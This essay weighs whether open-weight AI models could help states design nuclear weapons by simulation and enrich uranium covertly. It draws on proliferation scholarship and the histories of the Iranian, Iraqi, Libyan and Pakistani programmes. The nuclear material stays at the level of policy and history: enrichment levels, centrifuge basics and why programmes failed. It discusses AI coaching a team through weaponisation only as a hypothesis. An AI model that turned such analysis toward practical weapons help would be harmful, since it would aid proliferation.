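# Open-Source AI and Nuclear Proliferation: Weapon Design by Computer, Covert Uranium Enrichment and the Odds of Detection

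## What a nuclear weapons programme needs, and where AI enters the argument

Nuclear proliferation is the spread of nuclear weapons to states that do not have them. Nine states have them now. A government that wants to build the weapons usually has to work in secret, because other governments will try to stop it, and most secret programmes have been discovered before they produced a bomb. Artificial intelligence might change the odds of detection. The main worry is large language models, which are trained on huge quantities of text and can answer questions, write code and work through scientific problems.

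In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (*Risk Analysis*, 2025), David Allison of Yale University and Stephen Herzog of the Middlebury Institute of International Studies warned that in a few years open-source AI "could potentially enable in silico weapon design ...". In silico design is design by calculation and simulation instead of physical tests. Enrichment turns natural uranium into reactor fuel or, taken further, into material for a bomb.

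"Could potentially" is a double hedge, and Allison and Herzog qualify the claim further in the surrounding sentences. They say just before it that those who look for secret programmes probably have the advantage today, and just after it that AI might instead bring much better surveillance and that both futures are plausible. They describe a possibility without giving it a probability, so the useful question is what else would have to be true for it to happen.

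The timing gave the claim much of its force. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025 and the United States joined on 21 June, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA warns nuclear non-proliferation regime 'is on the line'*. Israel's prime minister said Iran could have a weapon in a very short time if it was not stopped; Iran denied having a weapons programme. *Risk Analysis* received the manuscript on 9 July, about two weeks after the fighting stopped, and the paper's opening lines cite the strikes as a reason to find covert work before it reaches an advanced stage.

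Events in Iran show how quickly war and refused access can make outsiders lose track of a nuclear programme they know well, even without new technology. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the inspectorate based in Vienna, had verified more than 400 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent only days before the first strikes in June 2025, according to its *Update on Developments in Iran (6)* (2025). The United States and Israel attacked again in February 2026, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Conflict With Iran*. By November 2026 Iran had still not let inspectors into the sites bombed in 2025, and the highly enriched stock remained unaccounted for, as Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*. The agency also does not know the exact location of one enrichment plant. Iran declared the plant on 12 June 2025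 and inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing began that day, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

### The parts of a programme

A programme starts with a political decision, and most governments never take it. According to MIT News, the political scientist Vipin Narang counts at least 29 states that have made some effort to go nuclear, 19 that tried to build a bomb and 10 that succeeded. South Africa, one of the 10, later dismantled its arsenal. Software does not supply the motive, but it could affect the decision indirectly. Allison and Herzog argue that governments once deterred by the complexity of the task may come to see it as feasible.

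A nuclear weapon also requires fissile material, meaning highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium. Producing it takes industrial facilities, a supply of uranium and a lot of time.

Design knowledge covers how to make a working weapon out of that material. It includes ordinary physics and engineering, as well as tacit knowledge, the skill that people gain by practice and pass on in person. Documents do not fully capture this skill.

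With a correct design, a state still has to build and run the plant that produces the fissile material, and then make the weapon's components. Much of the equipment also has civil uses, so supplier countries control its export.

A nuclear weapons programme also needs an organisation that can keep scientists, engineers, money and suppliers together for years, through mistakes and changes of government. A state can have able physicists and still run a bad programme. This requirement is easy to overlook because it is not a technology.

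A nuclear weapons programme does not physically require secrecy, and the United States and the Soviet Union were strong enough that nobody could stop them. Weaker states need secrecy, but some parts of a programme are harder to hide than others. Weaponisation, the work of turning fissile material into a usable weapon, can take place in small laboratories and is difficult to observe. Enriching uranium and separating plutonium need larger facilities or give off detectable emissions. Allison and Herzog explain that this is why monitoring has long concentrated on material.

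That difference matters a great deal for their claim, which combines design by computer with covert enrichment. Covert enrichment is the more important part, because outsiders rely on seeing enrichment and already struggle to see design work. If AI enabled design by computer but not covert enrichment, a would-be nuclear state would have a better design but would still struggle to get material unnoticed.

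### Enrichment, the treaty and the inspectors

Natural uranium is more than 99 per cent uranium-238. Only about 0.7 per cent is uranium-235, the form that can sustain a chain reaction, and enrichment raises that share. Nearly all commercial reactor fuel is enriched to between 3 and 5 per cent, according to the US Department of Energy's *Uranium Enrichment, Explained* (2025). Uranium above 20 per cent counts as highly enriched and is used mainly in naval reactors, nuclear weapons and some research reactors. Civil and military enrichment are the same process carried to different levels, so a country with a fuel industry has skills and equipment that would also serve a weapons programme, whether or not it intends to build weapons. Outsiders find that intention hard to judge.

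The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* of 1968 is an attempt to manage this overlap. Members that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 count as nuclear-weapon states, and they promise not to transfer nuclear weapons or help others get them. All other members promise not to make or acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspection of all their nuclear material in peaceful use. In return, the treaty affirms an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, and all parties undertake to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

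The word "enrichment" does not appear in the treaty, so the treaty does not expressly forbid a member to enrich uranium under inspection, even to high levels, for a peaceful purpose. A member may also withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. A state can therefore come quite close to a weapon without openly breaking the rules.

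Safeguards are the inspections and accounting by which the IAEA checks that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. The IAEA says they aim to deter the spread of nuclear weapons by detecting misuse early. Inspectors cannot physically stop misuse, and other governments decide how to respond to their warnings, so safeguards work only if a warning comes while there is still time to act. A technology that reduced the time needed to build a weapon would therefore weaken safeguards even if it did not help conceal the work.

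### Hedging, hiding and sprinting

States have pursued nuclear weapons in different ways, which Allison and Herzog describe using three of Narang's strategies.

- Hedging is building up the technical capability, usually under the legal cover of a civil programme, while putting off the decision to make a weapon. Narang's examples include Japan and South Korea.
- Hiding is pursuing the weapon in secret, in the hope of presenting the world with a finished arsenal.
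- Sprinting is going for the weapon openly and as fast as possible. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, China and India did this.

Narang (2017), in *Strategies of Nuclear Proliferation*, describes a fourth strategy, sheltered pursuit, in which a great power tolerates or protects the programme of a state it finds useful, as he believes the United States did for Israel and China for North Korea. It makes sense that the 2025 article omits this strategy, because a sheltered state depends more on its patron's patience than on staying hidden, so changes in detection affect it less.

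AI would matter most to states that hide their nuclear programmes, and such states have a poor record. Iraq, Libya and Syria all failed. Narang credits only South Africa with carrying a hidden programme through to a weapon, but he expects more attempts. As Shaw (2022) explains in *Nuclear Proliferation Is Nuclear Strategy*, a review of Narang's book *Seeking the Bomb*, Narang predicts a state's approach by considering in turn whether it faces an acute threat, whether a great power guarantees its security, whether its politicians agree on wanting the bomb, whether outsiders could stop it by force or sanctions, and whether it has a protector. Most of the remaining candidates are vulnerable and unprotected, so his theory predicts that they will hide their programmes if they go ahead.

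Narang says that his model gets more than 85 per cent of the historical cases right. That is a good score, but the set of cases is small and includes only states that at least explored the option. Shaw objects that the theory does not cover the majority that never did. It would be wrong to use the model to estimate how many countries will want a bomb in 2035. It does give a reason to care about the odds of detection, since a state can change its strategy. Allison and Herzog suggest that a hedger may start to hide if it thinks detection has weakened, and that a hider may sprint if it fears exposure. Shaw had already noted in 2022, without mentioning AI, that new fuel-cycle technology could make hiding easier if detection did not keep pace.

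### Which actors the claim is about

"Proliferator" can mean several quite different things, and AI would help each of them differently.

A state with a nuclear industry already has the engineers and facilities, and often has the fissile material or the means to make it. Allison and Herzog estimate that about ten technologically advanced members of the NPT have complete knowledge of the fuel cycle and have not built weapons, mostly because they have decided against it. AI might shorten these countries' work on weaponisation, which takes different skills from making fuel, but they already know how to enrich uranium.

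A state without a nuclear industry has far more to learn, so in principle an expert AI system could help it more. But it would also need far more facilities, equipment and uranium, all of which suppliers can refuse to provide and intelligence services can notice.

A non-state group, such as a terrorist organisation, has no territory where it could count on running an enrichment plant undisturbed for years, so it would realistically have to steal or buy fissile material. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) therefore lists terrorist acquisition of material as a separate threat from latent weapons programmes in states. The main defence against it is guarding existing stocks, which depends little on the quality of language models.

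So the claim is mainly about states. Covert enrichment is an industrial undertaking, hedging and hiding are government strategies, and the numbers in Allison and Herzog's model refer to attempts by states. But they estimate the rate of secret attempts partly by assigning a small yearly probability to each of the ten or so countries that already know the fuel cycle, which are the countries that least need AI to teach them. Allison and Herzog would presumably answer that such countries still lack experience of weaponisation, and the article does suggest that two or three more of them might try once AI has reduced that obstacle. This is a reasonable argument about weapon design, but it gives much less support to the half of the claim about enrichment.

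### Open-weight and hosted models

A language model consists mostly of its weights, the large set of numbers that training produces. The developer of an open-weight model publishes these numbers, so anyone with suitable computers can download the model, run it privately and train it further for their own purposes. People often call such models open-source, as the 2025 claim does, although the term strictly implies more, such as publishing the code. A hosted model stays on the developer's computers, and users reach it through a website or a programming interface. This lets the developer watch for suspicious use, refuse requests and close accounts. The developer can do none of this with a downloaded copy of an open-weight model.

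### The claim as a chain

Allison and Herzog's sentence about open-source AI depends on four propositions, though they do not set them out as numbered steps. For the claim to hold in full, all four must be true for both design and enrichment, and there is no reason to expect the same answer for each.

1. AI supplies expertise. The argument here is economic. Developers train models to be good at mathematics, coding and science because customers pay for it, and knowledge relevant to weapons comes along with the rest, without anyone setting out to build a weapons model. In the worst case that Allison and Herzog consider, leading systems rival a whole weapon design team within a few years. They also say that the expertise of the models they knew in 2025 was often narrow, and that models could be less reliable than human researchers.

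2. Expertise was the obstacle. If a shortage of skilled people kept states from the bomb, a machine that stands in for those people removes the shortage. This looks like the weakest link, and part of the case against it comes from the article itself, which credits the past success of monitoring to the difficulty of acquiring fissile material and the visibility of large nuclear facilities. Expertise is not on that list. The political scientist Alexander Montgomery has also argued that states may struggle to absorb new technologies into nuclear programmes, as weak institutions have struggled before. Allison and Herzog reply that general-purpose AI is so common that most states will already have people who can use it, and they compare Ukraine, where drone-racing hobbyists became the core of the military drone effort. The comparison is good evidence that skill with a consumer technology spreads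 quickly. But a drone is cheap and anyone can buy one, and neither is true of highly enriched uranium.

3. Open weights put the expertise beyond control. Here the article is brief. It says that some developers restrict the release of weights, and it calls for export controls to cover open-weight models that someone could adapt for proliferation. It does not compare what a state could do with a downloaded model with what the same state could do with a hosted one, or with its own scientists and a good library. The word "open-source" in the claim needs that comparison to carry any weight.

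4. Detection does not keep up. Commercial technology improves more or less continuously, whereas detection has tended to improve in jumps after a crisis, as when the discovery of Iraq's secret programme in 1991 led to wider powers for inspectors. Allison and Herzog express the balance as a Relative Advantage Index, the proliferator's capability score minus the detector's, and they start it in 2025 with the detector well ahead. For the claim to come true, then, it is not enough for AI to help the side that is hiding. It has to help that side by more than it helps the people looking, and for long enough to use up their lead.

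## Weapon design by computer: what knowledge and simulation can replace

A government that has never built a nuclear weapon must recruit or train physicists, engineers and programmers to design one. Allison and Herzog think AI could replace some of them, so a state with a good enough language model could manage with a smaller or less experienced team.

A model could collect published research from many fields and explain it to people trained in only one. It could write and run scientific software, so that a few people could do calculations that once occupied a whole department. It could also guide inexperienced staff through unfamiliar work and answer their questions as they came up, as a senior colleague would. Allison and Herzog particularly emphasise this guidance, suggesting that a model trained on published science and technical manuals could coach a less experienced team through weaponisation.

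The argument also covers computing in general. Researchers can increasingly simulate what they once had to work out laboriously or check in a full-scale test, and many of the tools are free or on sale. Simulation saves time and can also help keep a weapons programme secret, because a test explosion is one of the easiest parts to detect and a state that trusted its simulations could do without one.

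Allison and Herzog concede that high scores on standardised tests can mislead, because a model that passes an exam may still lack the competence of a person who passes it. In 2025 even the best models needed human review on complex work where mistakes have serious consequences. They also discuss the sceptics' view that a language model cannot produce new science because it learns from existing science. They thought this view was losing ground in 2025, and it has lost much more since. It was never a good reason to feel reassured about a first nuclear weapon, which requires no new science because a newcomer is repeating what other governments first did in the 1940s.

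### The Nth Country Experiment

How much AI adds depends on how hard the design work was without it. In the 1960s, an American weapons laboratory tried to find out how hard it was through the Nth Country Experiment, named after the unknown next country that might get the bomb.

The Lawrence Radiation Laboratory in California ran the experiment from May 1964 to April 1967, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019). It hired three physicists with new doctorates and little or no experience of nuclear physics, and asked them to design a nuclear bomb using only unclassified information. Working part-time, they achieved "a workable nuclear weapons design in a period of about three years", according to a State Department notice posted by the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents.

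If three beginners could do this with the libraries and computers of the 1960s, then design knowledge was within reach of many governments long before language models existed. AI might cut the three years to one, or let weaker physicists succeed. But three part-time salaries are a tiny share of what a nuclear weapons programme costs, so the saving would be small. A country can also work on the design while it produces its fissile material, so if the material takes longer, finishing the design earlier would not give it a weapon any sooner.

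Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace takes a similar view of design knowledge in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026). The scientists of the Manhattan Project, the wartime American bomb programme, understood even before their first test that there was no essential secret they could guard to stop the bomb from spreading. Panda writes that parts of the work were complex, but that there was no particular reason to think a determined state would fail. Governments have therefore concentrated on controlling material.

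The experiment has limits as evidence. It involved only three people, all able physicists picked by a weapons laboratory. It produced a design on paper, so it did not show that they could have built the weapon. The government that judged the design workable could also compare it with more than twenty years of its own nuclear tests, whereas a new nuclear state would have nobody with that experience to check its design.

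### What documents leave out

The main case against treating weapon design as a solved problem comes from MacKenzie and Spinardi, two sociologists at the University of Edinburgh. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), they argued from the historical record and designers' recollections that tacit knowledge is crucial to making nuclear weapons. They concluded that the weapons could be "uninvented" in an important though qualified sense. If design work stopped and no new generation learned the craft, a later government would have to go through something like the original invention again.

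In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper summary of the research, MacKenzie and Spinardi compare tacit knowledge to knowing how to ride a bicycle. Most people can ride one, but few can explain how, and nobody learns it from a list of instructions. Laboratory work is similar. Someone who knows a science only from books will usually fail at a delicate experiment the first time, and even an experienced scientist sometimes needs a colleague to demonstrate it.

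The physicists of the Manhattan Project underestimated the work of designing and engineering a bomb. They expected the hard part to be producing the fissile material, and the future Nobel laureate Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. Los Alamos ended up with several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had not taken seriously.

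Other countries then tried to copy the result. In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of an American bomb. Soviet scientists were among the best in Europe and Stalin gave them top priority, but they took four years to reproduce the bomb, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to create it. Britain had people who had worked on the original, but its copy also took longer than the Manhattan Project and differed significantly from the original.

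These delays are weaker evidence than they look, because the Soviet Union and Britain had to build an industry as well as a bomb. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge that producing plutonium took a massive effort in a country devastated by war. It is hard to tell how much of the four years was due to missing know-how.

In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, a 2013 article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, Dennis describes a cleaner case, the first years of the Livermore laboratory, which the US government set up in 1952 as a rival to Los Alamos. Livermore's designers had access to all of Los Alamos's written knowledge and did not have to produce their own material, but their first two tests failed. Dennis attributes this partly to inexperience and partly to ambition, since they wanted weapons completely different from the existing ones. The episode shows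 that documents are not enough for an original design, but it is less informative about a state that is content with an old one.

The Nth Country Experiment and the tacit knowledge argument can be reconciled because they address different tasks. The experiment was about producing a workable design on paper, whereas MacKenzie and Spinardi were writing about everything needed to turn a design into a dependable weapon. They also say their research does not rule out the possibility that people willing to take short cuts could build a crude device reasonably quickly. South Africa's programme took this approach to some extent, though US intelligence followed it in reasonable detail.

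Dennis reaches a moderate conclusion that fits both. A programme without tacit knowledge will probably fail more often in its early stages, cost more and take longer, but it will probably not stop. He calls the lack of such knowledge a "show slower". The delay still gives other governments time to notice the programme and respond, but AI could shorten that delay.

### Can a model pass on skill?

Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* includes MacKenzie and Spinardi's definition of tacit knowledge as knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly". Some of this know-how is unwritten only because nobody has bothered to record it, and a language model that has learned a great deal about related subjects might work it out. Other know-how, such as a machinist's feel for when a cut is going wrong, may be impossible to put into words. A model that learns mostly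 from text can help much less with that.

History gives Allison and Herzog some support, because a task can come to require less tacit knowledge. Dennis describes how the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA, at first worked in each laboratory only for the one technician with "golden hands". Manufacturers later built that skill into a machine, which laboratories now buy and train people to use. Similarly, a laboratory that wanted a particle accelerator in the 1930s often had to hire a student of the inventor, but companies now sell them.

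But many laboratories wanted to copy DNA, and they could publish their failures and pay for better equipment. Nuclear weapons have no such market, and weapon designers mostly recorded their mistakes in classified files, so a commercial model has little to train on. It is more likely to help with the ordinary skills a weapons project needs. Dennis points out that newcomers need explicit and tacit knowledge in many supporting fields, from metallurgy to experimental physics. Developers already train models in subjects like these for commercial reasons.

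Allison and Herzog offer little direct evidence on this point. Their worst case, in which AI rivals whole design teams, depends especially on "compressing tacit knowledge", for which they cite two 2025 works on tacit knowledge inside language models. Whether a model can teach a technician a practical skill is a different question, best answered by watching technicians try to learn one from a model.

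Governments have so far preferred to hire people. Iran reportedly brought in a former Soviet weapons scientist, which Dennis interprets as an attempt to buy tacit knowledge. China reportedly gave Pakistan bomb blueprints in 1982, but Dennis thinks they did little to speed up Pakistan's programme. Both examples rest on public accounts of secret activities, so they deserve some caution. If they are right, an AI model could add a lot if it worked like a visiting expert, but would add little if it worked like a very good set of documents.

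The standards of the American laboratories are a poor measure of what a newcomer needs. According to Dennis, the laboratories take about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a creative weapons designer, and even at the height of the Cold War only about 50 people had reached that level. Those people were improving an advanced arsenal. The designers of the first bomb had never built one and, unlike any newcomer today, did not know for certain that it was possible.

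### Whether states could absorb the technology

A useful model would still have to fit into a working organisation, and Alexander Montgomery's doubts concern this requirement. His *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies* divides the spread of a technology into four stages. In diffusion, new users get access to it. In adoption, they put it into production or widespread use. In integration, they change their existing systems to incorporate it. In stabilisation, other governments try to contain or reverse the spread.

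Anyone can download a model in an afternoon, which completes the diffusion stage. Montgomery argues that programmes tend to get stuck later. Mistakes in a complex technology are easy to make and hard to diagnose. A country may lack the engineers, suppliers and industrial base that a design requires. A large programme built around one method is difficult to switch to another. Bad government makes these problems worse. Personalist regimes, in which one leader dominates, seem to pursue nuclear weapons more often than other regimes but succeed less often. States that ask for outside help are often the least able to use it.

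Montgomery's main example is the network of A.Q. Khan, the Pakistani engineer who stole enrichment plans from a European company and later supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea. Montgomery argues that the network on balance slowed the spread of nuclear weapons, though many people assume it accelerated it. The plans were incomplete and came without the original designers' know-how. Khan himself said that the Iranians and Libyans "didn't have the required infrastructure, the trained manpower or technical know-how". The shared equipment also helped Western intelligence agencies trace the network from one customer to the next. Montgomery acknowledges that North Korea did better, because it chose well and quickly began making the parts at home.

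Allison and Herzog reply that Montgomery is comparing AI with hardware. They argue that AI spreads and improves much faster than earlier technologies and can automate the transfer of tacit knowledge, which was missing in the older cases. They add that a state might combine AI with 3D printing to avoid some foreign suppliers.

They are right that the comparison is imperfect. Khan's customers got flawed documents and worn-out parts, and they had no patient teacher to adapt the instructions to local conditions. A good model might do that, which would lower one of the barriers on Montgomery's list. It would do much less about the others. Pakistan's programme, for example, suffered from competition between its uranium and plutonium branches and from a lack of oversight of Khan, problems that better technical advice does not solve.

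A novice also has trouble recognising bad advice. Montgomery warns that AI's fragility and lack of transparency may reduce confidence in its results among analysts who look for secret programmes. A weapons team would have the same problem, and could safely ask few outsiders for a second opinion.

Neither side has tested its position directly. Montgomery's doubts apply to emerging technologies in general, and most of what he writes about AI concerns detection, so he does not examine what happens when engineers in a weak state can consult an expert system every day. Allison and Herzog cite no nuclear programme that has tried this. The historical record favours Montgomery, and the strongest reason to doubt that it will continue to is how much AI has improved since all three wrote.

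### What a simulation depends on

Design by computer also requires trustworthy simulations, and better programmers can only partly provide them. A simulation combines equations for how something behaves, measured properties of the materials, and approximations where the full equations would take too long to solve. Any of these can be wrong. Engineers check the results against measurements of the real thing, then trust the program for similar cases. Car makers can rely on simulated collisions because they have also crashed real cars. If they simulate a vehicle unlike any they have crashed, the program will still produce an answer, but they won't know how accurate it is.

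A language model can do a lot to reduce programming errors by finding bugs, writing tests and comparing one method of calculation with another. It can do much less about equations that leave out something important, because this kind of error shows up only when someone compares the result with a measurement. Running the program repeatedly does not help, since every run contains the same mistake, and a faster AI model trained on the program's output learns that mistake too.

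Between 10 and 30 per cent of US nuclear tests served to confirm that the country's design programs could predict an explosion reliably, according to research that Dennis summarises. By the mid-1990s a program could run to a million lines and needed the most powerful computers in the world. The designers whom MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed at Los Alamos and Livermore still insisted that the programs did not remove the need for human judgement. Designers have an interest in saying so, and computing has changed greatly since then. But faster computers do not provide test results to check a program against, and a newcomer starts with none of its own.

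A state can still build a nuclear weapon without a test explosion. In 1995 MacKenzie and Spinardi described Israel as the most notable of several states that had done so. Such a government needs to believe that its weapon would probably work, and its enemies have to allow for the possibility that it would. Simulation could strengthen the government's belief, justified or not. Dennis, by contrast, argues that Iran would not know whether it had a working device without a test.

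So AI-assisted simulation would be most reliable for old and relatively simple designs, where a competent state needs it least. The further a state moved from those designs, for instance to make a warhead smaller, the more it would depend on predictions it could not check. AI could reduce the work of calculation in both cases, but a government with no test record would still not know how far to trust the results.

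### Who gains most

Governments that have tested many weapons are in a much better position to benefit from AI. Austin Long of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology makes this case in a short paper for a February 2026 meeting of the Federation of American Scientists. He expects that AI could speed up weapon design, as it can drug design, if the designers have substantial data on how weapons perform. The United States has the most such data, from decades of testing and from stockpile stewardship, the long-running scientific programme that combines test results with high-performance computing and simulation. Russia, Britain and France might benefit too. Long writes that "the rich will get richer". Without comparable data and investment in modelling, he thinks AI is unlikely to change how nuclear weapons spread to new states.

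The more than 60 specialists at the meeting discussed similar uses. They thought AI might automate parts of nuclear weapons research, particularly where laboratories have a lot of data, as they do on simulated explosions, the ageing of weapons and safety. They saw less risk in this than in using AI to advise leaders on nuclear decisions.

In such a laboratory, an AI agent (a system that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision) could use programs that staff had already checked against real explosions, and experienced designers could spot errors in its results. It might also make old records easier to search as the people who wrote them retire, which would ease the loss of skill that MacKenzie and Spinardi described. A new nuclear state could download a similar agent, but it would not have the tested programs, experienced designers or old records.

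Long's argument applies better to advanced weapons than to a crude first device, since the three physicists of the Nth Country Experiment worked without classified test data. For a state that would settle for a crude device, the better reason to expect little from AI is that design was not the main obstacle.

Long allows one possible exception, China, which already has nuclear weapons. It can afford the computers and the modelling, but it has carried out far fewer tests than the United States or Russia. If it obtained more test data, or resumed full-scale testing, Long thinks it could improve its designs very rapidly by Cold War standards. That would make old test records more valuable to a thief than they used to be, along with any AI model that a weapons laboratory had trained on them.

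## Uranium enrichment: why material remains the main obstacle

A government with a perfect weapon design still cannot build a weapon without fissile material. Highly enriched uranium does not occur in nature, so a country has to make, buy or steal it, and no lawful supplier will knowingly sell it for a bomb. Plutonium, which North Korea used in its first test in 2006, also has to be made in a reactor and then separated in a chemical plant.

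Enrichment plants usually use gas centrifuges, which spin a gaseous uranium compound at high speed to separate the slightly lighter uranium-235 from the rest. One centrifuge achieves very little, so a plant needs many that run together reliably for a long time. A country also needs a supply of uranium, factories to prepare it, and technicians who can spot and fix problems. It must spend heavily for years before it produces anything a weapon could use. A language model might help with the planning, but the country would still have to build the factories.

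The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, says in *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026) that the "principal bottleneck" for a "malicious actor" is getting good nuclear material, not a lack of dangerous knowledge. It reached this view after 2025 workshops with the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP) and other specialists. The workshops dealt with theft and sabotage at civilian nuclear sites, so the "malicious actor" would steal material, whereas the states in Allison and Herzog's claim would make their own. The forum left out weapon development because studying it requires classified information, and it describes its findings as preliminary. The conclusion also suits AI companies, since it implies that the security of nuclear sites may need more attention than the abilities of models.

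Allison and Herzog accept much the same point for states, writing that even with "superintelligent design aids", a programme would be limited by its material and by how much its plants could process. The best evidence on states, though, is the record of governments that attempted such programmes.

### Four programmes

Nuclear weapons programmes became slower as knowledge spread. They should have become faster if scarce knowledge had been the main thing holding states back. The political scientist Jacques Hymans showed in *Botching the Bomb* (2012) that all seven countries that launched dedicated weapons projects before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten that launched one later, only three had succeeded by 2012, after about 17 years on average. Six had failed, and Iran's programme was still going.

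Pakistan is one of the three. It decided to build a bomb in 1972, after losing a war to India, and first tested one in 1998, though it could probably have assembled a weapon about a decade earlier. Montgomery argues that A.Q. Khan's stolen centrifuge plans slowed Pakistan down, because it dropped its plans for a simpler machine in favour of Khan's and had to change the rest of its enrichment plans to match. He cites an estimate that Pakistan took six years to complete its centrifuge, compared with an average of two years for countries that developed a simple one by themselves. Pakistani industry could not make everything the programme needed, so the programme depended on a network of foreign suppliers that other governments could disrupt. Pakistan's great advantage was that successive governments wanted the bomb badly enough to keep paying for it.

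Iraq got much less for its money. Its dedicated project began after Israel bombed the unfinished Osiraq reactor in 1981. By the Gulf War ten years later, Iraq had spent $1 billion without producing any weapons-grade uranium. It hid most of the programme, and inspectors who arrived after the war were shocked to find many large, well-equipped secret sites. Equipment and secrecy had not been enough to produce the material. A last-minute attempt to use enriched reactor fuel, which Iraq had bought legally in the 1970s, also soon stalled.

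Hymans puts most of the blame on Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, who took control of the programme in the mid-1980s. Kamel set scientists against one another, made them repeat work colleagues had finished, and demanded a change of technical plan whenever progress seemed to stall. In 1987 he asked the head of the centrifuge team how long the first machine would take. The team head thought it would take two years but was afraid to say so, and said one. Kamel gave him 45 days, and the machine broke on its first test run.

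Malfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a political scientist who interviewed former scientists and officials from Iraq and Libya, takes the Iraqi programme more seriously. In *Why some dictators get nuclear weapons*, she writes that Iraq was close to a breakthrough when the end of the Gulf War interrupted the programme. At a seminar that VCDNP (2017) summarised, she argued that Iraq could have had a weapon during the 1990s if Saddam had not invaded Kuwait. Hymans thinks the programme had already collapsed from within, but if Braut-Hegghammer is right, the war did more than Kamel to keep Iraq from getting the bomb.

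Libya is a clearer failure. It bought everything Khan offered, and when its ruler, Muammar Gaddafi, gave up the programme in 2003, inspectors found much of the equipment still in its packing crates. Braut-Hegghammer explains that Gaddafi had dismantled the institutions of the Libyan state to keep power in his own hands. The programme struggled to find qualified people, and almost every new initiative soon stalled. The Libyan authorities nevertheless believed they were only five years from a bomb. Montgomery adds that Gaddafi may have wanted the programme largely as a bargaining chip, which would help explain the unopened crates.

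Iran needed about 25 years to start accumulating uranium enriched to 20 per cent, even with Khan's help. That help included a centrifuge that Iran's own engineers recognised as a poor design. They could not test a machine based on a new design until 2009, and the following year the Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iranian equipment. American and Israeli officials consistently expected faster progress. In the 1990s they mostly estimated that Iran would have a bomb by 2000, and when that date passed they moved it to 2005, then 2010, then 2015.

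But Iran did eventually make highly enriched uranium, and most of the 400 kg that inspectors verified in June 2025 came from plants they could visit. According to Reuters, the bombing that month destroyed or badly damaged every Iranian enrichment plant except the one at Isfahan, which inspectors have never seen. The 2026 war hit nuclear sites again, according to *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* in Hürriyet Daily News. Iran's delays therefore came from poor equipment, sabotage and war, and perhaps also from its leaders' choice to stop short of a weapon. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much of the delay was deliberate.

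Iran is also a partial exception to the rule that material is the main obstacle. A state that already holds a stock of highly enriched uranium has overcome much of that obstacle, so help with design and weaponisation would be more useful to it than to a state just starting out.

A shortage of published science did not determine the outcome in any of the four cases. Inexperience did matter, and a capable AI model might have made up for some of it, but the model could have done very little about Kamel's deadlines, Libya's lack of staff or the bombing of Iran.

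### How far management explains the failures

Hymans thinks that bad management explains most of the slowdown since 1970. Nuclear research needs many highly educated people who are committed and cooperative, which he thinks they are when managers respect their professional judgement. The early nuclear states mostly did this, and even Stalin left Soviet physicists a good deal of autonomy. Most later programmes arose in developing countries with weak civil services, where rulers tried to motivate scientists through greed and fear. Staff treated this way learn to avoid attention and blame others. Money mattered less than one might expect, since China succeeded despite famine while Iraq and Libya failed despite their oil wealth.

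Hymans accepts that the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the obvious rival explanation for the slowdown, closed off the easiest routes to a bomb, but he says it became a formidable obstacle only in the 1990s, at least 20 years after the slowdown began. Military strikes have a mixed record. The attack on Osiraq pushed Saddam from vague intentions into a full weapons project and aroused the national pride of scientists who disliked his regime. In 1991 American bombs mostly missed Iraq's nuclear sites. Some analysts attribute the slowdown to leaders losing interest, but Hymans thinks leaders lose interest because their programmes are going badly.

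Montgomery's figures cover only 17 countries, and the early and late groups differ in more than their management. Sweden, Japan and West Germany all explored nuclear weapons and went no further, which he attributes largely to the lack of a clear motive. When capable countries like these drop out, the ones that continue are more likely to be badly run. The slow average since 1970 is therefore a poor guide to how fast a well-run country could move if it later decided to pursue weapons.

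Iran's record also fits Hymans's argument only partly. In 2012 he recommended leaving Iran's politicians to hinder their own programme, and warned that attacks might unite Iranian scientists behind it. By 2025 Iran had built up a large stock of highly enriched uranium but still had no weapon. The attacks since then are a much bigger test of his warning than the attack on Osiraq was, but without inspections outsiders cannot see how the scientists have responded.

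Hymans's book also covers failed projects in Yugoslavia and Argentina. In its review of the book, the Carnegie Endowment (2013) drew the more modest lesson that a nuclear programme is more likely to fail if its leaders do not organise it around specific, realistic goals. This is easier to defend than the claim that management explains most of the slowdown, and it still means that technical advice cannot solve a large part of the problem.

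AI might help a badly run state in a way that Hymans had no reason to consider in 2012. AI agents do not need motivating, so a ruler who could replace some of the scientists with them would depend less on the goodwill of the rest. This would be an advantage in calculation and planning, but a much smaller one in an enrichment plant, where people still have to install the machines and keep them running. The ruler could also still disrupt the work by setting impossible deadlines and changing the plan.

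### Kemp's challenge to technology controls

Scott Kemp of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, a former science adviser at the US State Department, thinks the technical barrier to enrichment fell decades ago. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), he argued that better manufacturing tools and easier access to information should eventually put enrichment within reach of developing countries, and that this had probably happened already. The basic centrifuge dates from the 1960s and has changed little since, while the countries that might want to build one have become far more capable.

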